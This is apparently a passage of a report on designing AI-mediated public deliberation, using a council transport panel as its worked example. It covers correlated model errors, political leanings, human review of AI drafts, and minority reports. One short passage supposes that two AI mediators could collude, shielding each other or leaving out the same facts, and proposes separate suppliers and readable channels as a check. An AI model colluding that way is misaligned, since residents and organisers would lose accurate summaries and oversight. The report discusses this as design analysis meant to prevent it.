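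Buying mediators from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate models may not solve this problem.

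*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) explains why variety helps so little. The study had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models, judge the same claims, and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find out what each model took to be true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

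If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both make the same mistake is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the panel's drafting mediator and a critic would each miss 20% of the residents' 60 comments. If their errors are independent, both would miss 4% of the comments, or two to three. The next table shows the results when their errors are correlated.

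| Critic | Error correlation | Comments that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, overlooks 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% (about 6 of 60) |
| Different family, overlooks 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% (about 5 of 60) |
| Same family, overlooks 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% (about 4 of 60) |

In this example, how careful a critic is matters more than how different it is. Organisers can measure both by deleting some comments from a practice draft and counting how many of the deletions each critic notices.

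Adding more AIs can't recover a point that they all miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds this limit in a comparison of 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science, every model got some of the same problems wrong, so no way of choosing among their answers could have helped. This almost never happened on multiple-choice versions of the same science questions.

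Part of that difference is luck, since with enough models, one will usually guess the right letter. Still, the difference suggests giving the critic narrow tasks. Asking the critic whether the draft covers each of the 60 comments in turn, instead of asking what is missing, gives it less chance to overlook the same things as the drafter.

### Shared political leanings

The studies of errors involve questions with right answers, but a frame can be one-sided without containing a mistake. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They compared the answers with a list of 243 arguments, mostly written by a professional debater, and measured which arguments each model included, how much space it gave them and which it kept when it had to be brief.

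All eight models emphasized libertarian arguments more than authoritarian ones on social questions, and left-wing arguments more than right-wing ones on economic questions. Grok 4 was a partial exception, as it included slightly fewer left-wing economic arguments than the balance of the list would predict, though it gave them more space. The economic results rest on only nine questions. Each model failed to endorse 26% to 35% of the arguments in any answer of up to 200 words, even after five attempts at each length. A second model might supply some of the missing arguments if it does not omit the same ones.

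*PoliticsBench* (2026) reports similar leanings from role-play conversations. Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Only Grok scored on the conservative side, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. If every available mediator leans the same way, the panel is like the resident with AI 1 and AI 3, and no mix of mediators will remove the bias.

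Models' leanings vary by subject and prompt. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models all leaned the same way on only 8 of 24 issues. Different ways of prompting changed Mistral's stance on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini's on 5. Organisers can therefore create some of the missing opposition by assigning sides, but they should test whether the model changes its emphasis to match. National political labels are also a poor guide to local disputes, such as one about cycle lanes, so the test should use the panel's own questions.

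### What rivals miss and what they cost

Competing mediators work best against one-sided framing that a rival is able and motivated to expose. If one mediator calls a £700,000 cut to road repairs a "rebalancing", a mediator arguing for repairs will probably call it a cut. Neither is likely to mention the 12 residents who want school crossings, because crossings don't help either side. A critic that checks the draft against all 60 comments is better suited to catching that omission. Anyone who wants mediators with assigned sides could add a third for views that fit neither side.

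Collusion is harder to detect. Two mediators can protect each other without exchanging a message if honesty would hurt both, as with AI 1 and AI 3. A supplier that provides both mediators could also instruct them to leave out the same facts. The council can use separate suppliers, keep each from learning who the other is, and let the mediators communicate only through texts that residents can read. These measures don't help if the mediators have the same bias.

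Organisers can catch a few shared mistakes by asking each AI about both a statement and its opposite, a check that Gorbett and colleagues use. If the drafter and the critic both accept "this draft cuts spending on repairs" and "this draft does not cut spending on repairs", both have made a mistake. The check can't find cases where both accept only the false statement, because those look the same as cases where both accept only the true one.

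All the designs give residents more to read. At two minutes for a 400-word text, reading three drafts instead of one adds four minutes for each of the six issues, or a total of 24 hours across the panel. Two opposing arguments in place of one summary add 12 hours. A critic that raises ten objections per issue adds 30 hours if residents spend half a minute on each, though they could read only the objections that at least one table wants to discuss.

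Assigning mediators to opposing sides can also reduce a question about amounts to a choice between two positions. Suppose one mediator argues that the town should spend more on buses and another argues that it shouldn't. A resident may want to spend £450,000 if the evening service improves and £300,000 if it doesn't, but neither mediator would have much reason to describe that position. Assigning sides therefore suits yes-or-no questions better than budgets.

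With parallel drafts, the panel has no single agreed text until it chooses one, and three drafts can produce a majority cycle just as three options can. Combining the best parts of each doesn't always work. If residents take £600,000 for buses from one draft, £500,000 for cycle lanes from another and £700,000 for repairs from the third, the total is £1.8 million, which exceeds their £1.5 million budget. They would do better to vote on complete drafts and then amend the winner one issue at a time.

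## Human review of AI-generated options and statements

In human review, a person examines an AI mediator's text before the group votes on it. Someone has to notice when the panel's preferred figures exceed the budget in total, and the same person could check whether the mediator's drafts reflect what residents wrote. The organisers have to decide who reviews the text, what the reviewers see, what they may change and when the review takes place.

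A facilitator already knows the process but may work for the council. The organisers could instead appoint three reviewers, such as a bus supporter, a road repairs supporter and a resident from neither side. They could also ask all 60 residents to check the text, which works differently and is discussed below.

If reviewers can only approve or reject a draft, they will hesitate to reject a mostly good one ten minutes before a vote. Letting them rewrite it makes them second authors. As a compromise, they could send the draft back with a list of the comments it left out. They would then need to check the new version, because the mediator still chooses how to fix it.

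Human review prevents more damage when it happens early. An AI mediator typically sorts comments under headings, drafts options for each heading and then writes a statement. If it creates no heading for school crossings, for example, the options and statement will probably omit them too. Reviewers should therefore check the headings before the mediator drafts any options, and check the statement before the vote.

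### Why reviewers need the original comments

Suppose 12 of the 60 residents on one panel ask for school crossings, and nobody on another panel does. The mediator writes the same statement about buses, cycle lanes and road repairs for both. Even a careful reviewer who sees only the statement can't tell that it leaves out the first panel's request for crossings.

Reviewers who read only the final text can catch a wrong total or a cut described as a "rebalancing". Seeing the rejected candidates helps a little more, because reviewers can then find options that the mediator drafted and dropped, though not options it never drafted.

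To find omissions, a reviewer picks a comment and traces it forward to a heading, an option and a sentence in the statement, noting where it disappears. The reviewer also traces each sentence back to the comments that support it to find additions, such as the Habermas Machine's proposal on voter turnout, which no participant had made.

Reviewers who are short of time can trace a random sample. If g of the n comments express a view and the reviewer reads m of them, the chance of missing that view completely is

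(n − g)/n × (n − g − 1)/(n − 1) × … , with m terms.

| Comments read out of 60 | Chance of seeing a view that 12 residents hold | Chance of seeing a view that 3 residents hold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 28% |
| 12 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 88% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Reviewers can read everything a panel of 60 writes, but they often can't do this for a national consultation. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how officials there handle this. Their tool uses LLMs to list the themes in the responses and later to mark which themes each response mentions. Between these two steps, officials read a random sample of responses and may keep, reword, merge, split, drop or add themes.

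The department's example has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of the responses. Officials should read 120 responses to be 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once. A view that appears in only 1% of the responses, or 50 of them, still has about a 30% chance of being absent from the sample. The tool also searches separately for rare themes, but officials would have no independent check on any it missed.

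### Whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers may miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking hard enough for evidence against it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined about 40 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence he reviewed suggested that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because people assume that somebody is checking them.

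Evaluations of consultation tools give a more favourable picture, but much of it comes from people who saw the AI's answer first. They often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the AI's themes that the reviewer accepts) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the AI found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer marks a comment as about buses and crossings, and the AI marks it as about buses only, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

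| Department for Transport's results | People worked without seeing the AI's output | People started from the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the AI found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for matching themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The department acknowledges that reviewers in the second column may have anchored on the AI's output. But the gap between the columns does not measure automation bias, because the data differ and the team also improved the tool along the way. Paid crowd-workers answered eight of the 11 questions behind the first column, while the second uses only live government surveys. The first column is the safer guide to what the tool misses on its own.

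The UK government's Incubator for AI built a similar tool called Consult. In the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked how the tool had sorted 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits into themes. When one person reviewed a response, they left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.816 between Consult's themes and theirs. When two people reviewed the same response, they chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.710. The evaluation presents this as evidence that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

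That conclusion doesn't follow, because both reviewers also started from Consult's answers. Suppose a draft contains ten choices and two reviewers each change two, with no overlap. Each reviewer agrees with the draft on eight choices, but they agree with each other on only six. They would agree more with the draft than with each other even if every change was a correction.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* makes another uneven comparison, this time for a review of the water industry. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores in the same release are a fairer comparison and are much closer, at 0.79 and 0.82 for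 Consult and 0.74 between the groups.

Reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, so they mostly corrected omissions. For 4.5% of responses, they marked that the point was missing from the list of themes. Their changes moved the most common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. That is reassuring for a ministry that wants to know the main concerns, but less so for people whose points are missing from the list, who at 4.5% would be three residents on the panel.

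The results for messages from an organised campaign are harder to interpret. Consult's F1 score was between 0.42 and 0.46 when two people reviewed each response, and about 0.86 in a later phase with one reviewer. Officials may have improved the list of themes between the phases, as they did for the main consultation, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept Consult's output.

Organisers can't tell from these figures how many errors the reviewers missed, but they can estimate it with the same deletion test that they would use on an AI critic. If a reviewer finds six of ten deliberately deleted points, along with three that the mediator itself left out, the mediator probably left out about five and the reviewer missed about two of them. This assumes that the deleted points are as hard to spot as the real omissions. Reviewers can also reduce anchoring by reading the comments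 and listing the main points before they see the mediator's draft.

### AI-written notes on X

The social network X gives human reviewers the final say over a large volume of AI text. Its Community Notes are short texts that add context to misleading posts. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and X publishes it only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes while only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers in mid-2025.

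In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13.1% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. But raters judged just 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful. The other 86% or so had no verdict, often because too few people had rated them.

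The AI notes had a disadvantage unrelated to their quality, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Their notes therefore tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and the scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

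X's AI writers can produce Community Notes much faster than X can find people to rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown, but every one of those notes still needed volunteers' ratings. The wait for ratings matters because notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

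A panel also needs a rule for text that nobody has had time to review. On X, an unreviewed note stays hidden, which keeps unchecked claims from readers but holds back good notes too. The transport panel can't vote on a hidden statement, so it could postpone the vote or use the residents' original comments. Approving the draft automatically would give the mediator the most influence when the reviewers are busiest.

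Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers suggest changes to notes that its Grok model drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The feedback generally made notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the main claim. But the jointly written notes were published less often than notes by people or AI alone, and a shortage of raters was again a major obstacle.

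Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. This may be sensible for fact-checking, but on the transport panel a mediator might ignore a comment about framing, such as "this summary treats buses as a traffic problem", as subjective. Reviewers should therefore be able to change the framing themselves, not just suggest changes to the mediator.

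### What happens outside the text

A statement can reflect every written comment and still leave out a resident who stopped talking after someone laughed at her idea. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. The mediators described work that a reviewer of documents would not see: calming people down, improvising when their training didn't fit, and winning enough trust to guide people they had no authority to command.

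Thirteen of the mediators talked about caucusing, or meeting each side separately. People may admit something in private that they would not concede in front of an opponent, and the mediator can ask awkward questions, such as whether they could pay what they are offering. Mediators also look for the reason behind a demand. One said that a person who wants the temperature turned down may be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. If that person only writes "turn the temperature down", even an accurate summary will miss the reason.

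Of the 21 mediators, 16 wanted some form of AI support during sessions, as long as it did not take over. But Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that AI agents would also create work, because mediators would have to supervise them, explain them and sometimes resist them. Checking drafts during a session leaves a facilitator with less attention for the participants.

These mediators mostly handle disputes at work, in families and between businesses, so a public panel will need some of these skills less. It still makes sense for one person to stay with the participants, notice who has gone quiet and offer them a private conversation, while someone else compares the draft with the comments.

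### Letting participants correct their own views

Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, software that lets people check and challenge an AI's interpretation of their discussion while they are still in the room. Residents know better than any reviewer what they meant, so they can catch misunderstandings that an outsider would miss, although this check can't add the views of people who didn't attend.

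Such corrections matter even more when an AI speaks for someone who is absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user has an AI delegate. The delegate interviews the user, stores a description of their views, and can then join discussions without asking them. It writes an opinion, ranks the available statements and may propose its own. The platform picks the winning statement by the Schulze method.

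Users can edit all of this at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. Once a week, it emails each user the recent action by their delegate that an LLM judges most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates had submitted opinions through the platform's own system ever revised one.

There are signs that the delegates weren't right often enough for this to be good news. Opinions that delegates wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Some users may have had similar views, but the delegates were probably also repeating the model's usual answers. It would be a mistake to treat a user's silence as approval.

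The corrections that users did make had limited effect, because editing the stored description changes what the delegate does next but not the opinions it has already submitted in other discussions. The platform also can't distinguish a correction to the delegate from a change of mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it is.

The same low rate of correction would hide a large omission on the transport panel. If each of the 12 residents who want crossings independently had an 8 in 91 chance of objecting, there would be a 33% chance that none did. On average, about one would object, and the organisers could easily mistake that objection for one person's complaint. Whenever they receive an objection, they should search the other comments for the same point instead of counting objections.

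Residents in a room with time set aside will probably respond more often than users of a website. The software could show each resident their own comment next to the sentence meant to reflect it, or next to a notice that no such sentence exists. They would then have to choose between "this represents me", "this gets me wrong" and "I have changed my mind". The choice should be mandatory because an optional button would bring back the problem on Habermolt.

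### Whether review only moves discretion to the facilitator

A reviewer who can drop options and rewrite sentences can steer the group as well as any mediator can. People are not automatically fairer than an AI, as the moderators' unrepresentative lists of questions showed. If a facilitator deletes the option of crossings because she thinks they belong in the schools budget, the residents lose it just as they would if the AI had never drafted it.

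As a safeguard, organisers can require the human reviewer to give a reason for every rejection, as Barcelona's city staff had to, and store it with the edit. Officials who used the Department for Transport's tool had to justify each theme on the final list with a comment. Organisers can also require the reviewer to cite at least one resident's comment for every addition, so that she can't introduce a project of her own.

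The mediator's stated reasons won't reveal a bias that consists of many small, defensible choices. Reviewers from opposing sides are better at spotting this kind of bias, but the organisers need a rule for when they disagree. One reviewer can protect a slanted sentence if both must agree to change it, or remove a good one if both must agree to keep it. Printing both versions gives neither side a veto, though it makes the text longer. The third reviewer can look for points that help neither side, such as crossings.

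These measures leave the reviewers some discretion but make their decisions easier to challenge, since a resident can ask a named person why a particular comment was removed. This only helps if residents can see the changes before they vote and have a few minutes to appeal.

### Time, delay and token review

Officials who used the Department for Transport's tool reported taking 160 minutes on average to review 100 responses, with times ranging from 45 minutes to five hours. At that average pace, one person would need 96 minutes to review 60 comments. The table assumes that each resident writes one comment per issue.

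| Form of review | Total time per issue | Delay per issue | Omissions it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people read a 400-word statement | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | None |
| Three people compare it with all 60 comments | 4.8 hours | 96 minutes | Any point that somebody wrote down |
| All 60 residents check their own comments | 3 hours | 3 minutes | Points whose authors object |

For six issues, the three reviewers would spend about 29 hours in total and the residents 18, not counting time spent revising drafts. The full comparison would take each reviewer 96 minutes per issue, which is too long for a coffee break, so the organisers should schedule it overnight or between weekends. The residents' check is short enough to fit before each vote.

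AI can still save a lot of time even with human review. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation, normally £80,000 to £100,000, by 50% to 70%. But a large saving can also mean that people checked very little. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response. In the benefits consultation, the median check took 19 seconds. At that pace, checking 50,000 responses would take 264 hours. The experts may have had good reason to check only a sample, but readers need to know how large it was.

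A fast review isn't necessarily careless, since nineteen seconds is enough to read a 30-word comment and glance at its themes. Reviews are more worrying if reviewers approve long drafts faster than anyone could read them, never send one back, or miss most of the planted omissions. Tight schedules make these problems more likely. Hindi (2025), in the University of Michigan article *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases and little time.

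A facilitator may have no real choice but to approve an AI-generated draft if 60 people are waiting to vote and there is no alternative text, because rejecting it would mean sending everyone home. The organisers can give her an alternative by keeping the residents' own wording ready for the ballot. If they can provide neither an alternative nor enough time to compare the draft with the comments, they should label the draft as unreviewed so that residents know they have to check it themselves.

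## Guaranteeing minority reports and other channels for dissent

Even if the reviewers restore school crossings to the draft, the other 48 residents may outvote the 12 who want them. The council then reads a statement about buses, cycle lanes and road repairs, and has no way of knowing that a fifth of the panel wanted crossings. A minority report prevents this. It is a statement of dissent, written or approved by the dissenters, that the organisers must publish with the main result.

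### What AI summaries lose

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, measured how well LLMs summarise public opinion. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then judged an AI summary on several points, including how well it represented that opinion. Together these form the DeliberationBank dataset. The researchers used the judgments to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion, then used it to compare 18 LLMs.

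For two of the questions, about tariffs and about how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most people's. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than those who said no. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. People's five-point ratings cover only half of that scale, so a gap of 0.08 amounts to about two-thirds of a rating point. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

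Zhu and colleagues also looked for minorities by using software to pick out the tenth or so of opinions whose wording was least like the others. One of these opinions supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Summaries represented these opinions less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

Of the people who felt outnumbered or had an unusual reason, fewer than 10% were in both groups. If each group made up a tenth of the sample and the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 5%, so feeling outnumbered and having an unusual reason are nearly unrelated. People with a rare argument often don't know that it is rare, and people who feel outnumbered often write hesitantly about common concerns. Organisers will miss people with rare arguments if they only invite objections, and will miss people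 who feel outnumbered if they only search the text for unusual comments.

These scores are the model's predictions, which had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's actual ratings (compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM). If the model underrates summaries of hesitant writing, part of the gap is measurement error. The paper's introduction also lists order bias among the problems it identifies, but its own test showed no meaningful effect of order, and the test is probably more reliable.

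The Canadian government used LLMs, with human review at several stages, to process responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared 5,253 responses on two topics with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. It scored each response by its similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in the summary, and counted a person as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By that measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on one topic and 15.3% on the other.

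Those totals provide little information, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation below its average. The differences between groups are more informative.

| Group of similar responses | People | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
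| Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

The table shows a less consistent pattern of excluded dissent than the "unambiguous" one Mahajan describes. The summary covered one sceptical group almost completely and missed half of a group that wanted regulation. One of the six sentences about trust mentions strong scepticism. Still, the worst-covered group on each topic was a critical one, and a minister who read only the summaries would have learned little about what those people objected to. Short responses also scored lower, which disadvantages residents who find writing difficult.

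### Why the Habermas Machine seems to do better

The Habermas Machine's results point the other way. Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and each group statement into a position on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They then estimated the weight w that best fits

statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion

Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight in the first statements was also 0.29, in proportion to their size, so those statements leaned towards the majority. After the critiques, in which the minority objected, their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements.

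Both findings can be true because the researchers measured different things under different conditions. A dissenter in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote one of about five opinions in a group, while a dissenter in Zhu and colleagues' test wrote one of 1,000. Nobody could object to the DeliberationBank summaries, but dissenters in the small groups could criticise the draft, and the extra weight appeared only after they had done so.

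The word "minority" also has different meanings. Tessler and colleagues use it for the smaller side of a yes-or-no question, and they measure how far a statement leans to each side. A statement halfway between "spend more on buses" and "spend less on buses" would score well even if it left out crossings. In their later essay, they call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves ideas beyond a mixture of the original opinions.

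The weights are averages, so some groups may have ignored their minority while others gave way to it. Outside raters saw no difference between the machine and human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view. Participants' opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The transport panel has features of both studies. Each table resembles a Habermas Machine group with twice as many members, but merging the six tables' statements compresses 60 opinions into one text. If residents can criticise only their own table's statement, the minority can't object to the merged text, where opinions are most compressed.

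### Protecting minorities within the main statement

A voting rule could protect minorities in the main statement itself. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. They propose choosing only from the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no group has the power to block. A group of t people out of n can block a statement if all of them prefer more than

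1 − t/n

of the possible statements to it. The paper adds a small allowance to this threshold, because its method has to estimate preferences from samples. Suppose the mediator drafts 32 candidates for the panel of 60.

| Size of group | Candidates that all its members must prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 resident | Cannot block any candidate |
| 10 residents | 27 of 32 |
| 12 residents | 26 of 32 |
| 30 residents | 17 of 32 |

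A minority's power therefore grows with its size. If a candidate statement describes the parents who want crossings as selfish, the 12 can block it because they will all prefer nearly every other candidate. But they cannot use the veto to get crossings into the final statement. If only three candidates mention crossings and the 12 disagree about the rest, there is no set of 26 that they all prefer.

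Dissenters' power also depends on which statements the mediator puts in the pool. If the mediator filled it with variations on the statement they dislike, they would have fewer than 26 alternatives to prefer. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the candidates needs broad support among the voters, which brings back the problem of who controls the agenda.

Giving the minority a share of an average offers even less protection. Suppose 48 residents want £400,000 for buses and 12 want £900,000. The average is £500,000. If the 48 claim to want only £275,000, the average falls to the £400,000 they actually want. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) proves that when a system averages two groups' reported preferences, the majority can always find a report that produces its true preference, whatever the minority reports. The majority cannot use this tactic to change a separate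 text that the minority controls.

### Dissent rules in legislatures, courts and citizens' panels

Legislative committees have long published dissent. The European Parliament's (2025) rules of procedure let committee members with a minority position attach a written declaration of up to 200 words to the explanatory statement in a committee's report. The rule sets no minimum number of signatures. The committee's chair settles any disputes about the rule, which is a weakness if the chair belongs to the majority.

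In the US House of Representatives, members who submit minority or dissenting views must sign them, according to the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. Members who agree with the main report need not sign it. Dissenters also need to see the report. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* describes how the Foreign Affairs Committee gives its members the draft at least 24 hours before filing it, so that they can prepare their views. Reports often display dissent prominently too. For example, the title page of the House Committee on Rules' (2025) survey of its own work includes the words "together with minority views".

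Courts differ on whether judges may publish dissents. Any US Supreme Court justice may publish one alone, as John Marshall Harlan did in 1896 when the Court upheld racial segregation on trains. The Court rejected segregation in schools 58 years later. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one judgment and no dissents, which hides disagreement but makes it harder for a government to punish a judge for a vote. Residents who dissent may want similar protection from their neighbors, so a panel could check the signatures on a minority report and publish only the number.

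Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review comes closest to the transport panel. In 2010, a panel of 24 residents studied a proposal for longer mandatory prison sentences, and 21 opposed it. The official voters' pamphlet printed a statement from each side, with the number of panellists who supported it, so the three in the minority could put their case to every voter in the state. Voters passed the measure, so a pamphlet with only the panel majority's view would have omitted the side that won. The result doesn't prove that the three were right or that the panel was unrepresentative, since the 21 had heard evidence that most voters had not.

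### A rule for the transport panel

If the panel's report has six parts, one for each issue, each part's share of the 60 residents is ten. Justified representation sets the same threshold for a place on the issue list. Any ten residents could therefore publish a minority report. If each resident may sign only one, there can be at most six minority reports.

The ten should not have to sit together. The 12 who want crossings are spread two to a table, so a rule that required even three signatures from one table would shut them all out. They also need a way to find each other. When a resident tells the software that a draft misrepresents them, it could offer to show the objection anonymously to the whole panel and let others sign it.

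If a minority report needs the support of ten residents, a group of nine cannot file one, even if all nine use wheelchairs and the budget removes every dropped kerb. Letting any resident append a note solves this, but most councillors would not read 60 notes in full.

| | Minority report | Individual note |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Any ten residents | Any one resident |
| Maximum length | 200 words | 50 words |
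| Greatest possible total | 1,200 words (6 minutes' reading) | 3,000 words (15 minutes) |
| Placement | Directly after the part it disputes | Annex, sorted by issue |

The panel can have both minority reports and notes of dissent. A report shows the council that a sizeable group disagrees, while notes ensure that no objection is lost. If ten notes make the same point, the organisers should ask the writers whether they want to combine them into a report.

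The dissenters need the final text at least a day before publication. They may sign a minority report even if they voted for the main statement, since they can accept the budget as a whole and still object to one part. The chair may check the report's length, signatures and lawfulness, but not the quality of its argument. If a report misstates a cost, the organisers should print a labelled correction beneath it and leave the report unchanged.

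The first page of the main report should list the minority reports with their signature counts. Any shorter version should include one sentence from each minority report, written by its authors. Otherwise, an AI-written summary for busy councillors could drop the dissent that the full report had to include.

### What the AI may do to a dissent

The mediator should not shorten, merge or rewrite minority reports. In Mahajan's analysis of the Canadian summary on education, five of the 20 concepts that matched participants' own had become milder, and across the two topics the softening mostly affected language about urgency, opposition and risk. An LLM made those classifications, so the exact count is uncertain. But changing "dangerous" to "a matter of some concern" understates the dissenters' objection, and they are the best judges of whether a rewording has done that.

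A complete ban on AI help would go too far, since people who feel outnumbered are often hesitant writers. A resident could ask an AI to correct spelling, translate a text or turn a spoken complaint into a draft, as long as all ten signatories approve the final version. The AI should preferably be a different one from the AI that wrote the statement they object to.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) offers a little evidence that AI mediation leads junior members to write more in groups that also have senior members. Juniors wrote an average of 709 characters when an AI mediated, compared with 578 without AI and 535 when the AI supplied counterarguments of its own. The number of messages was about the same with mediation as without AI, and individuals varied widely. Longer messages also don't guarantee that anyone listened.

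Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI could combine participants' dissenting notes, and that a system like the Habermas Machine could then select the notes with broad support to show the main group. Requiring broad support would suit factual corrections, which people on all sides can accept, but it is the wrong test for a minority report because it would not protect dissent that only a minority supports.

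### Reporting disagreement as a result

A minority report treats dissent as an exception to an agreed statement. Some researchers would drop the assumption that the group should agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that even Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the same AI mediator could be prompted to highlight where people disagree.

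*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that uses simulated participants. An LLM proposes a list of people affected by a policy and gives each a demographic background and a set of values. These personas then make proposals and object to each other's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats an objection as conceded if nobody answers it. If the personas don't converge, the system reports the disagreement as a result, along with the reasons for each position and an assessment of its likely effects under several sets of values.

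*EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes over data centres. It gives two personas the same evidence, has one respond to the other and sets out the exchange in a table, on the grounds that disagreement over values belongs in the public record.

The transport panel could borrow KITA AI's rules of debate without its simulated people. In a minority report, dissenters would quote the sentence they dispute or name what is missing, and the majority would have to answer in a sentence or two. If the 48 in the majority cannot say why crossings should get nothing, that would also be useful for the council to know.

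### AI that voices missing views

An AI can also represent people who are absent from a discussion. Low and colleagues let the AI delegates on Habermolt add a candidate statement when the delegates judge that an important position is missing. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built personas from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. During a text discussion, their AI picked the persona whose view was most clearly absent, described that persona and argued from its perspective with evidence from a prepared library. They compared this AI with another that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

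In eight sessions, four groups of four master's students tried an AI mediator in two roles, raising missing views and seeking agreement. Fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the AI raised missing views. They didn't move against the group's leaning any more often, so the missing views seem to have kept people where they were. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that a mediator that looks only for common ground may push a group further in the direction it already leans.

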